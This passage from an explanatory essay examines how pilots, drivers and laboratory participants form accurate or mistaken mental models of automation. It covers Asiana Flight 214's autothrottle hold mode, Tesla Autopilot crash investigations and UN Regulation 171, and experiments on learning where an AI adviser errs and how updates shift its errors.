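The pilot at the controls was a captain with 9,684 flying hours, most recently on the Airbus A320. He was finishing his training on the 777, which he had flown for about 33 hours. The instructor beside him had 3,208 hours on the 777 but was supervising a trainee for the first time, according to *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014). A first officer watched from a seat behind them. The radio beam that usually guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye.

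The aircraft was about 400 feet too high five nautical miles from the runway. To descend faster, the trainee selected flight level change, a mode in which the automation controls speed with the angle of the nose and uses the engines to reach whatever altitude the pilot has set. He had recently set 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if the crew had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so it began to climb.

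The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, the part of the automation that moves those levers, into hold mode. In that mode its motors have no power and the levers stay where the pilot leaves them. The trainee left them at idle for seventy seconds.

The speeds below come from the NTSB's recorder data, which Albright reproduces at length in *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*. The target speed is the 137 knots that the trainee selected for the landing.

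| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | Against target | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1,300 | 165 | +28 | Trainee selects 137 knots |
| 55 | 1,000 | 151 | +14 | |
| 35 | 500 | 137 | 0 | Engines still at idle |
| 26 | 331 | 130 | −7 | |
| 19 | 219 | 122 | −15 | |
| 11 | 124 | 114 | −23 | Low-speed alert sounds |
| 7 | 90 | 110 | −27 | Instructor pushes the levers forward |
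| 3 | 39 | 103 | −34 | Lowest speed |

At 500 feet the aircraft was at exactly its target speed, but only for a moment, because it was still slowing down. Anyone who glanced at the airspeed just then would have thought the autothrottle was working. But the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute when it needed about 700, and the engines were turning at less than half the normal speed for that stage. Under Asiana's rules, the crew should have abandoned the landing at that point.

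### What the trainee believed

The trainee made one mistake about the state of the machine and another about a rule. He had apparently forgotten the 3,000-foot altitude setting when he selected flight level change, but he noticed the effect within seconds because the nose came up. The mistake about the rule had no such obvious effect.

The pilot flying the plane told investigators he had believed that the autothrottle would always hold the selected speed while it was on, and that if a pilot moved the levers by hand, it would take over again once the pilot let go. He also expected it to add power if the speed fell to a minimum, much as a protection on the A320 does.

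The 777 does have a feature like that, which pilots call wake-up, but it doesn't work in hold mode. In *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, Roger Cox (2014), who investigated flight operations for the NTSB, gives its threshold as 8 knots below the reference landing speed, which works out at 124 knots for this flight. The aircraft slowed through 124 knots about twenty seconds before impact, and wake-up would have brought the speed back to 137 knots if it had engaged. Cox adds that all three pilots had expected the autothrottle to engage and maintain the approach speed.

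### Why ordinary flying had not exposed the mistake

The trainee had made eight earlier flights in the 777, and every approach had used the radio beam. On an ordinary approach, the autothrottle is usually in speed mode, where it holds the selected speed, so his belief that it would hold the speed was correct each time he relied on it.

The autothrottle could be in hold mode without any loss of speed control, so the mode itself did not warn pilots of danger. It was in hold six minutes before the crash, as the aircraft descended through 6,300 feet, but the autopilot was on and kept the speed steady at about 210 knots by adjusting the nose. Two minutes later the trainee chose a different way of descending, which also returned the autothrottle to speed mode. A pilot could go through this on flight after flight and reasonably conclude that the automation always controls speed, when in fact it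 doesn't if the autothrottle is in hold and the pilot is flying by hand.

Pilots can also get the autothrottle out of hold by using the flight directors, which show each pilot where to point the nose. With the autopilot off, switching off both flight directors at the same time puts the autothrottle back into speed mode. According to the slides in the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention this effect. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching both off on a visual approach and then switching one back on, which may well have got some of them out of hold without their knowing it. On Flight 214 both pilots thought they had followed the habit, but the instructor's switch had stayed on throughout. If the instructor had turned his off for a moment, the autothrottle would have held 137 knots and the trainee would have landed once more without learning that his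 belief was false.

According to *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), William Bramble, who studied the human side of the accident for the NTSB, cited a 2012 study in which pilots estimated that about 42% of their learning about automation came from flights with passengers aboard. Learning this way works for situations that occur often. The instructor had a hundred times the trainee's experience on the 777, but it had not corrected his misunderstanding either.

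### What the manual and the classroom had taught

Asiana's chief 777 pilot told investigators that the autothrottle gives no low-speed protection in hold mode. He said this was in Boeing's operations manual but not in the airline's training course, though he thought his pilots knew it.

In a thread called *Boeing "thrust hold"*, members of a pilots' forum quoted what appears to be the manual's note that the autothrottle "will not automatically activate" when the pitch mode is flight level change. The note is accurate, but the trainee might have memorised it and still made his mistake, because he did not realise that it applied to him. He told investigators that it was irrelevant whether he had selected flight level change, because he had since disconnected the autopilot and was flying by hand. In fact the mode stayed active through the flight director, which was still on, so the note still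 applied.

The rest of the course probably strengthened the false belief. Cox found that the training slides left out the exception, and that the simulator session on wake-up showed the feature working but not how hold mode prevents it.

One of Asiana's ground instructors had nevertheless warned his classes, including the trainee's, about the problem, which he had encountered three times in flight. He called it an anomaly, which suggests an occasional fault, but it was a rule the autothrottle followed every time. According to Cox, whose talk Rosenkrans describes, Asiana did not change its manuals or ask Boeing about the problem.

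Some of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator knew a rule but failed to use it, whereas the trainee was still describing the wrong rule after the crash. He said he had followed the training programme but was not confident that he understood the system.

### Other pilots with the same belief

Investigators asked several of Asiana's training captains about a similar situation. One predicted that the levers would advance again as soon as the pilot released them, the same mistake the trainee had made. Another did not know which mode the autothrottle would be in, and two answered correctly. A contractor who had taught the airline's pilots in the simulator since 2006 did not learn that hold mode removes the low-speed protection until Boeing updated the manual in 2012. One training captain learned it only after the accident. This is a small group from one airline, but they were instructors,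 and after the crash they had good reason to look up the answer.

The confusion extended beyond Asiana. In 2010 an FAA test pilot was alarmed when the autothrottle on a new Boeing 787 did not maintain speed in hold mode, even though he had 500 hours on the 777, which uses essentially the same logic. European regulators shared his concern, and Boeing added clearer guidance to the 787's manuals. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member, recounts this in a statement that Albright reproduces, and says that nothing was done for the 777. The simulator contractor remembered a 2012 update, which suggests that Sumwalt's claim is slightly too strong. Still, Boeing had learned three years before the crash that an expert could misread the design.

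### Who or what was to blame

Nobody disputes what the autothrottle did. In a statement quoted by Wings Magazine, Boeing told the NTSB that "all of the airplane's systems performed as designed". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014), Boeing blamed only the pilots and pointed to the many signs at 500 feet that the approach was going wrong.

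Asiana admitted that its pilots had failed to monitor their speed. But according to AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014), it argued that inconsistent logic had disabled the protection against flying too slowly, and that the low-speed alert came too late for the pilots to recover. The airline thought its pilots' trust in the autothrottle had been reasonable.

The NTSB took a position between the two, somewhat closer to Boeing's. It found that the probable causes were the crew's mismanagement of the descent, unintentional deactivation of the speed control, inadequate monitoring of the airspeed and delay in abandoning the landing. The contributing factors included the complexity of the automation and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. Sumwalt dissented in part. He thought the trainee's expectation had created the conditions for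 the crash.

Boeing's best argument is that pilots can read an airspeed indicator without understanding hold mode. Cox thought the manual was unclear but still found it hard to understand why none of the three pilots acted. The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward 28 seconds after the speed dropped below the target. A normal thrust setting at 500 feet would have been enough for a safe landing.

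But the false belief also helps to explain the poor monitoring. Bramble argued that people look where they expect to find something, and that a crew who believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed would attend to the runway, the checklist and the descent. The crew were also tired and behind with their tasks. The word HOLD appeared on both pilots' displays, with a green box around it for the first ten seconds, and none of the three noticed it. The inadequate monitoring was partly a consequence of the wrong mental model, so it makes little sense to treat them as competing explanations.

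Cox also told the NTSB's public meeting that Boeing had used the same logic on its wide-bodied aircraft since the 767 in the early 1980s (AIN, *Asiana 214*, 2014). Pilots had landed safely with it for three decades, which counts in the design's favour, but many of them had still not learned the exception.

### The recommendations and what followed

In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to the FAA, the NTSB asked for changes to both training and design. The training changes included better 777 courses on the autothrottle's modes, a simulator demonstration of when the low-speed protection does not work, and an expert panel on how to teach automation. For design, the NTSB asked for a special review of how the 777 controls airspeed, to help manufacturers make such systems more intuitive, and a new kind of alert for aircraft that are both slow and close to the ground. The 777's existing alert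 was meant for cruising flight, when a crew has height to spare. In a separate letter, also titled *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked Asiana to let its pilots fly by hand more often and to have them switch off both flight directors on visual approaches when they were not following the directors' guidance.

Asiana added straight-in visual approaches to its training. Work on the alert has been slow. The FAA assigned it to an advisory group, the Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group, in 2018. The group's *Low Energy Alerting* (2021) proposed requiring a timely alert in any normal landing configuration, alone or combined with automatic protection. The requirement would apply only to new designs and major changes to existing ones. The FAA's *Low Energy Alerting Final Report* (2021), a web page that tracks the proposal, lists its status as "Open".

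A better alert would help even a crew with the wrong mental model, if it came early enough. On Flight 214, the alert sounded eleven seconds before impact. Tests suggested that a climb begun at that moment would probably have cleared the ground, but the crew took about four seconds to push the thrust levers forward. An FAA training committee has recommended teaching pilots to recover by hand from the unintended automation states already known for their aircraft. Manual recovery likewise does not require a pilot to work out first why the automation is in the wrong state.

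### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. Both had a flight-control function called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a pilot's command. It relied on one sensor although the aircraft carried two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification*. Before the first crash, Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. Michael Stumo, whose daughter died in the second crash, called it "then-secret" in his testimony to the US Senate, *Statement of Michael Stumo* (2020).

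The NTSB found that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed when they approved the design. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Sumwalt, by then the NTSB's chairman, said the pilots had faced many alarms at once. The first crew could not have had an accurate mental model of MCAS, however well they had studied. The second crash is less clear, because MCAS was public knowledge by then.

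Disclosure is the first remedy for withheld information, but at Asiana the information was already in a manual and had even come up in class, so more disclosure of the same kind would probably have achieved little. The two failures also call for different checks. Comparing the 737 MAX's manual with its software could have revealed that the manual omitted MCAS. The same comparison on the 777 would have found a correct note about flight level change. To find the problem there, somebody would have had to ask the pilots what they thought the autothrottle would do.

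## Drivers and partly automated cars

A person who buys a car with driver assistance becomes its overseer without formal training or testing. The system is simpler than an airliner's flight management computer, but its limits are harder to write down because they depend on the weather, the road and the surrounding traffic. Most drivers soon learn what the system does. They are much worse at learning the rare conditions in which it fails, and trouble-free driving can make them forget the ones they knew.

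### What the systems do and where they fail

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver sets and slows the car to stay a chosen distance behind the vehicle in front, but it doesn't steer. Lane centring finds the lane markings, usually with a camera, and steers the car between them. Cars that do both at once are at Level 2 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering body, which means the automation performs only part of the driving. The driver has to watch the road the whole time and remains responsible for what the car does.

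Adaptive cruise control fails mostly because its sensors miss things. *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) tested car owners on the common failures. The system may not detect a stopped vehicle in its own lane, or a motorcycle riding near the edge of the lane. It doesn't react to a traffic cone or a loose tyre. On a bend, it may lose track of the car ahead or slow down for a lorry in the next lane.

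Some of these failures make the car speed up. Suppose a driver sets the cruise control to 70 miles an hour and follows a car doing 65. The car in front changes lanes to avoid a slow motorcycle. If the sensors miss the motorcycle, the cruise control has nothing to follow and accelerates the car to 70.

Lane centring works only if the camera can find the lane markings and the tyres can grip the road. In some cars, turning the wheel firmly enough switches off the automated steering but leaves the cruise control on. The dashboard shows which functions are active, but it generally can't show that the sensors have missed something. To recognise when that has happened, drivers need a mental model of the system's competence.

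### Three descriptions of one cruise control

In 2013, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems, psychologists at Chemnitz University of Technology, published an experiment on how much the first description drivers read of a system matters. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Three groups of 17 people drove the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, using the same adaptive cruise control. One group had read a correct description of it, another had read an idealised one that left out its problems, and the third had read one that added problems which never occurred.

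As drivers used the system, the groups' mental models converged on that of the correctly informed drivers. Those given the idealised description learned about the missing problems by encountering them, while those given the exaggerated description gradually stopped expecting the problems that never appeared.

Beggiato also measured whether drivers acted on their beliefs. Throughout each drive, the drivers worked on a visual task on a separate screen, and he assumed that a driver who expected trouble would do less of it. The correctly informed drivers worked more slowly on the task as a difficult situation approached. Those given the idealised description did so only after they had met the problem once. Drivers who had read about imaginary problems were less watchful for them by the second drive.

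In this experiment, trust and acceptance rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers even though they met the limitations, so carmakers may have less reason to fear that a frank list of limitations would put customers off. Trust and acceptance also rose, from a lower start, in the group whose description exaggerated the limitations. In the group that had read the flattering description, both fell with every drive.

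*Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, by Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, also reports the second study, which took place on real roads. Fifteen people who had never used adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times in two months. Learning levelled off after the fifth drive, at about 185 kilometres or three and a half hours of driving. But limits that the manual described but the drivers never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models.

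Forgetting the imaginary problems helped drivers in the simulator understand the car more accurately, but drivers on the road forgot real limits in the same way. When driving is uneventful, nobody can tell whether a warning was false or described a real but rare problem.

A driver may go a full year without encountering a situation that a partly automated car can't handle. Suppose such a situation arises on one drive in 500, and a driver makes 400 drives a year. The chance of not encountering it all year is (499/500)⁴⁰⁰, or about 45%, yet a million such drivers would encounter it about 800,000 times a year. A driver who has had a quiet year can reasonably conclude that the situation is rare, but not that the car can handle it, since the year provided no evidence about that.

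Beggiato recommends that the car periodically use its display to remind drivers of its limits. Deliberately exposing drivers to edge cases, meaning situations beyond the system's capability, may also work. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (2023) describes a study of how the number and type of edge cases affect drivers' understanding of cruise control. *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS* (Goldin, 2023) reports that drivers who met rare edge cases as well as routine events understood cruise control better.

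### Six months with a new car

Carney and colleagues recruited 39 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control and followed them for six months; 37 completed the study. Participants took the same true-or-false test six times and rated their confidence in their answers. Eight questions covered what the system does and fifteen covered its limits.

| Week | Score on functions | Score on limits | Confidence |
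|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 57.5% | 70.6% |
| 4 | 90.2% | 64.5% | 79.4% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| 24 | 87.8% | 65.9% | 84.1% |

The owners understood the functions almost from the start. Their knowledge of the limits improved somewhat in the first month and then hardly at all, while their confidence kept rising. Only the increase in confidence was clearly too large to be due to chance. A driver who guessed on every true-or-false question and got nothing for the open ones would score about 40% on the questions about limits.

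The averages hide large differences between people. Carney and colleagues sorted the owners into four groups by final score and confidence. Subtracting the reported changes gives each group's starting point.

| Group at the end | Drivers | Overall score, first to last test | Confidence, first to last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score, confident | 10 | 75.3% to 90.5% | 74.4% to 93.6% |
| High score, less confident | 8 | 62.5% to 87.5% | 72.2% to 75.0% |
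| Low score, confident | 12 | 70.6% to 67.0% | 71.3% to 89.8% |
| Low score, less confident | 7 | 62.8% to 51.6% | 62.2% to 71.1% |

AAA (2022), the American motoring association, announced these results with a warning about a "small, overconfident group" of drivers, but this group was the largest of the four, with 12 of the 37 owners. Over six months, its members learned nothing measurable about the system but became much more confident. The airline captains were similar, in that thousands of hours of experience had raised their opinion of the automation but not their ability to explain it.

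The researchers counted "no confidence" as 25%, so the confidence figures are not probabilities and don't measure calibration directly. They also sorted people by their results on the last test, so anyone who happened to do well that day looks like a learner and anyone who happened to do badly looks like a forgetter.

At the end, 27 of the owners drove a simulator in which the cruise control missed a slow motorcycle, roadworks, and a car that had drifted towards the hard shoulder. Their test scores did not predict how soon they braked or steered. Carney and colleagues then added drivers from an earlier study, which had deliberately formed one group with strong mental models and another with weak ones. In the pooled data, people with higher scores reacted sooner in all three situations. The strong group, which had received a short but thorough introduction to the system, did clearly better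 than the six-month owners on the test and in the motorcycle event. This advantage can't be attributed to training alone, because the researchers had also screened people for that group.

An earlier experiment with 26 drivers supports the same conclusion. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) found that the mental models of people who already used cruise control influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it had no effect.

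### What owners expect from a name

Few owners take a test of this kind, and many first hear about a system through its name. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation that American insurers fund, surveyed more than 2,000 drivers for a 2019 study of five Level 2 systems. It told them the systems' names but not the manufacturers. When asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's system, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33% thought so for any of the other systems.

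That survey measured first impressions, mostly among people who didn't own the cars. In 2022 the Institute published another, of about 600 regular users. It found that 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, though none of the three was self-driving. Super Cruise has a much less suggestive name than Autopilot, so the name can't be the whole explanation. Super Cruise also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, and what a system lets people do probably shapes their beliefs at least as much as its name does.

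### The Autopilot investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, closed a long investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with a lane-centring function called Autosteer. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. The agency set aside 489, for example because another driver was at fault or the data were too poor. It divided the other 467 into three types:

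- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal, with 14 deaths.
- In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road and left it.
- In 111, the driver had switched off Autosteer by turning the wheel, apparently without meaning to, and the car left the road.

The last type is a form of mode confusion. The cruise control stayed on, so the car continued at speed with nobody steering. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives details for 55 of these crashes, 43 of which happened less than five seconds after Autosteer switched off.

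For 109 of the frontal crashes, the agency could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19. Where the records showed how drivers responded, 82% had braked less than a second before impact or not at all, yet they had satisfied Tesla's checks on driver engagement. *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*, an article in The Drive about an earlier stage of the inquiry, describes 11 crashes in which drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds.

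NHTSA concluded that Autopilot allowed drivers to do a great deal but checked their attention only weakly. It wrote that this led to a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It also criticised the name, which it thought suggested that the driver was not in control. Other carmakers used words like "assist".

The evidence for the gap is less direct than that phrase implies. The agency examined crash records, tested cars and compared Tesla with its competitors, but its account doesn't mention asking drivers what they had expected. A driver who knows that the car may not stop for a lorry can still be looking at a phone. NHTSA also couldn't calculate how often cars using Autopilot crash, because Tesla mostly received data only when airbags or similar devices fired, and airbags fire in about 18% of the crashes that American police record. The investigation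 found a pattern of crashes that attentive drivers could have avoided or made less severe, but without a crash rate it can't show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving.

Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings and reduce mode confusion. On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. The agency had identified 20 crashes in recalled cars, and part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and was easy to reverse.

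### Regulators and courts on the name

In 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles threatened to suspend Tesla's sales in the state over its marketing. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that the department backed down after Tesla began to phase out the Autopilot brand and specified when its more capable system, Full Self-Driving, needs supervision. Full Self-Driving is also a Level 2 system. The Dutch regulator approved a restricted version in April 2026 and stated that a car with the system "is not self-driving".

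In October 2026, Germany's transport ministry supported EU-wide approval of Tesla's Full Self-Driving but wanted it renamed, as Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. Within days, Tesla renamed it "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites. In the United States it is still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", as Lambert (2026) notes in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. Comparing the two markets won't isolate the effect of the name on drivers, because the European system is also more restrictive.

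American courts have said more about who is to blame for crashes than about what the systems are called. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one third responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a young woman standing beside a parked car, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Autopilot was on, and the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla argued that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrides the automatic braking. Tesla settled a lawsuit over another Autopilot death in 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

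In a separate case, buyers alleged that Tesla had deceived them into believing its cars could drive themselves. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that a federal appeals court ruled in October 2026 that they could not sue as a class, because nothing proved they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware. The court did not decide whether Tesla's claims were misleading.

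### What UN Regulation 171 requires

For cars, the nearest equivalent to Article 14 of the EU AI Act is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which came into force that September and sets conditions for approving Level 2 systems. It states that safe use requires "appropriate understanding by the driver" of what the system can do, but adds that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers will read or understand the manufacturer's materials. It sets requirements for manufacturers but not for drivers.

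Manufacturers must provide free, plain-language information on the system's capabilities, limits and modes, and must not describe the system misleadingly. They also need a strategy to encourage drivers to review this material, such as a notice at the start of a drive. Such a notice resembles Beggiato's periodic reminders, though inviting drivers to read about the limits is weaker than reminding them of a specific one.

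For mode awareness, the car must show whether the system is active or on stand-by, and the design must not cause confusion with other systems in the vehicle. The car must also warn the driver when it detects that it is approaching or has reached one of its limits. The car can't detect some limits, and the manufacturer has to document those and convince the authority that they don't make the system unsafe. The driver will get no warning of these limits on the road, so they are the ones a driver most needs to remember and, if they are rare, is most likely to forget.

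The regulation also requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The table shows the latest the car may respond when a driver looks away and ignores every warning, and how far it travels in that time at a constant 130 km/h.

| Seconds after looking away | Distance | Latest point for |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 181 m | First request to look at the road |
| 8 | 289 m | Stronger request, with sound or vibration |
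| 13 | 469 m | Alert to take over the driving |
| 18 | 650 m | Start of an automatic safe stop |

In 50 of the 109 Autopilot crashes for which NHTSA had timings, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds. A driver who looked away just as such a hazard appeared could hit it before the car was required to give any warning.

In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rule changes that allow hands-off driving on motorways and let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky "Level 2++" technology* (2026) that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. UNECE had already acknowledged in the original regulation that monitoring systems cannot directly detect such inattention.

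### Better information or closer monitoring

Monitoring works whatever the driver believes. By contrast, drivers forget information about the system's limits, many owners never read it, and a software update can make it obsolete. In most of the frontal Autopilot crashes for which timings are available, a driver could have avoided or softened the collision by seeing the obstacle and braking, which required no special knowledge of the system. Boeing made much the same argument about the airspeed indicator on Asiana Flight 214.

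A driver can watch an obstacle approach and still not act because he expects the car to. Trent Victor and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2018 study cited by Carney and colleagues. Seventy-six people drove a highly reliable automated car on a test track until it failed to respond to an obstacle in its path. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 (28%) still crashed while looking at the obstacle, so a camera tracking their gaze would not have detected a problem.

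The result is almost as much of a problem for the view that better information would help, because the researchers had explicitly told drivers about the system's limits and their own duty to supervise. Drivers who had just watched the car perform almost perfectly seem to have given that more weight than the instructions. UNECE anticipated this problem in its regulation, warning that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it always to work and to supervise it less.

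Based on the crash records, regulators who had to choose would do better to start with driver monitoring, because many drivers did nothing about a hazard that had been in plain view. A less suggestive name is easy to adopt and may prevent some false beliefs, but there is no good evidence yet that renaming a system changes how people drive. For drivers who are watching but wait too long to intervene, experiencing the failure somewhere safe is more promising. In a simulator, a new owner can see the system fail to detect a motorcycle on the first day, which might not happen for years in ordinary driving.

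## Laboratory tests of whether people can learn where a machine errs

In a laboratory, an experimenter can invent a machine, decide which cases it will get wrong, and test which patterns of error people learn. Most people can learn a simple pattern if they find out straight away whether the machine was right. They do much worse when the pattern has several parts, when it depends on something they wouldn't think to look at, or when the machine also makes errors that don't fit it.

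### The error boundary

An AI system's error boundary separates the inputs it handles correctly from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a function that takes an input and the AI's answer, and returns "true" if the answer is correct and "false" if it isn't. A person's mental model of the AI's competence is then her own version of that function, based on what she can see of each case.

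The error boundary is easy to confuse with the decision boundary, where the AI switches from one answer to another. A program that sorts hospital patients by their risk of being readmitted might put everyone over 70 in the high-risk group, but make most of its mistakes on young patients with low blood pressure. A doctor could know the age rule perfectly and still not know which patients to double-check.

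Bansal and colleagues thought three properties would affect how easily people learn an error boundary. One is parsimony, meaning how few conditions it takes to describe the errors. "Young patients with low blood pressure" is a more parsimonious description than "young patients with low blood pressure, or old patients with high blood pressure."

Another is stochasticity, which is how loosely the errors follow the description. If the program is wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure and right about everyone else, its error boundary isn't stochastic. If it is wrong about only 90% of them, the boundary is somewhat stochastic. This can happen because the outcome is partly a matter of chance, or because the program uses information the doctor can't see, so two patients who look identical to her may be an easy case and a hard one for the program.

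The remaining property is the task's dimensionality, the number of features that describe each case. It determines how many patterns a person has to consider. Three yes-or-no features give 12 two-feature patterns, such as "young and low blood pressure", and ten features give 180.

### An assembly line with an adviser called Marvin

Bansal and colleagues built a game in which workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI adviser called Marvin recommended an answer. The worker could accept it or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one.

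The game assigned defects at random, so nobody could learn to spot them by eye. Workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. With these payoffs, accepting Marvin's answer made money on average only if it had more than an 80% chance of being right.

The researchers hired 25 people for each version of the game through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't making an effort. That probably also excluded some who tried and failed, so the results may overstate how well people learn.

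On average, workers came closer to the best possible earnings as the game went on. One worker, for example, learned in stages that Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After an expensive mistake, she stopped accepting its advice on small red circles but kept accepting it on small blue ones, and lost money several more times. She learned about the blue ones, then slipped up on a red one again before she began rejecting the advice on all small circles. She needed dozens of rounds to learn this simple rule, even with immediate feedback on every decision, and made most of her mistakes before round 45.

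Workers earned more when a single pair of features described the errors, such as red squares, than when there were two pairs, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less as the number of visible features rose. But for a given number of features, they earned more as the single condition became more specific, even though its description became longer. Bansal and colleagues attributed this to the errors themselves being more specific.

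Real systems seldom fail on every case of one kind and on no others, so the results on stochasticity are the most relevant to them. In some versions, Marvin was wrong about 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the pattern and none of the rest. Workers still improved over time, though more slowly. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to half throughout.

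In all these versions, the best policy was to compute when the object fit the pattern and accept the recommendation when it didn't, but the evidence varied. When errors occurred on both sides of the boundary, a worker who followed the best policy still lost 16 cents on 15% of the recommendations she accepted, and each loss looked like a reason to doubt the rule.

The errors outside the pattern also made the rule much less valuable. Accepting a recommendation outside the pattern earned 4 cents every time if Marvin was never wrong there, but averaged 1 cent if it was wrong 15% of the time. A cautious worker might reasonably have pressed "compute" for everything. Some of the poor performance may therefore reflect the payoffs rather than an inability to learn.

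Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't choose between AI models on accuracy alone. People may make better decisions with a slightly less accurate model if they can learn where it fails but can't learn where the more accurate one does.

### When an update moves the errors

A mental model can also become wrong when the machine changes. *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, a companion paper by Bansal and colleagues from the same year, found that an update that makes an AI more accurate can still make the person and the AI perform worse together, if the new version fails on cases where the person has learned to trust it.

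For example, suppose Marvin inspects 100 objects and errs only on the 20 small circles. A worker who has learned this chooses the compute option for the small circles, accepts the other 80 recommendations and earns 320 cents under Marvin's payoffs. The company then installs a new version that makes only 10 errors. In update A, all 10 are on large red squares, which the old version got right, while in update B they are on 10 of the small circles.

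| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Earnings, still avoiding only small circles | 320 | 120 | 320 |
| Earnings, accepting everything | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Earnings, knowing exactly where the new errors are | 320 | 360 | 360 |

With update A, the experienced worker's earnings fall from 320 cents to 120, even though Marvin makes half as many errors. She would earn more if she knew nothing about Marvin and accepted all its answers. Because she relies on her old knowledge, she computes 20 objects that Marvin now gets right, and that knowledge doesn't help her catch the new errors. Update B is just as accurate but doesn't reduce her earnings, and she can earn more if she notices the improvement.

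Bansal and colleagues measure this difference as backward compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Update B scores 100%, and update A scores 87.5% because it gets 70 of the original 80 right. Pilots of the Boeing 737-300 had a milder form of the same problem with the three versions of their flight computer's software.

Updates to language models, the systems behind AI chatbots and many agents, also introduce new errors. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports significant regressions across various tasks after updates to the underlying model. It proposes a training method that makes a new version more compatible with the old one while keeping most of the gain in accuracy.

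It is hard to predict which cases an update will make worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines six updates to publicly available models, released over about two years. Whether the old version found a question hard or answered it with low confidence explained only some of the new errors, and fewer as the tasks got harder. No single warning sign worked best for every update. An overseer therefore can't assume that an update is safe wherever the old version was confident. Her provider can find some of the new errors by running both versions on the same test cases, but she can't tell from an announcement that accuracy has risen from 80% to 90% whether she has update A or update B.

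### Twenty-five ways to rank a feed

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine's complexity doesn't matter as long as its behaviour matches an idea people already have, although Bansal and colleagues' results might suggest that people can only understand simple machines. By looking at a picture, anyone can predict whether a neural network will label it a cat or a dog, even though nobody can follow the network's calculations.

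In their theory, people can predict an algorithm's behaviour accurately if, and only if, it meets three criteria:

- It is *available*: the concept behind it comes readily to mind. Ranking posts by number of likes is available, but ranking them by number of commas is not.
- It is *compact*: people can hold its behaviour in mind as a single idea. "Engagement" can be one idea even though it covers likes, views and replies. A formula that mixes likes, rudeness and recency is not.
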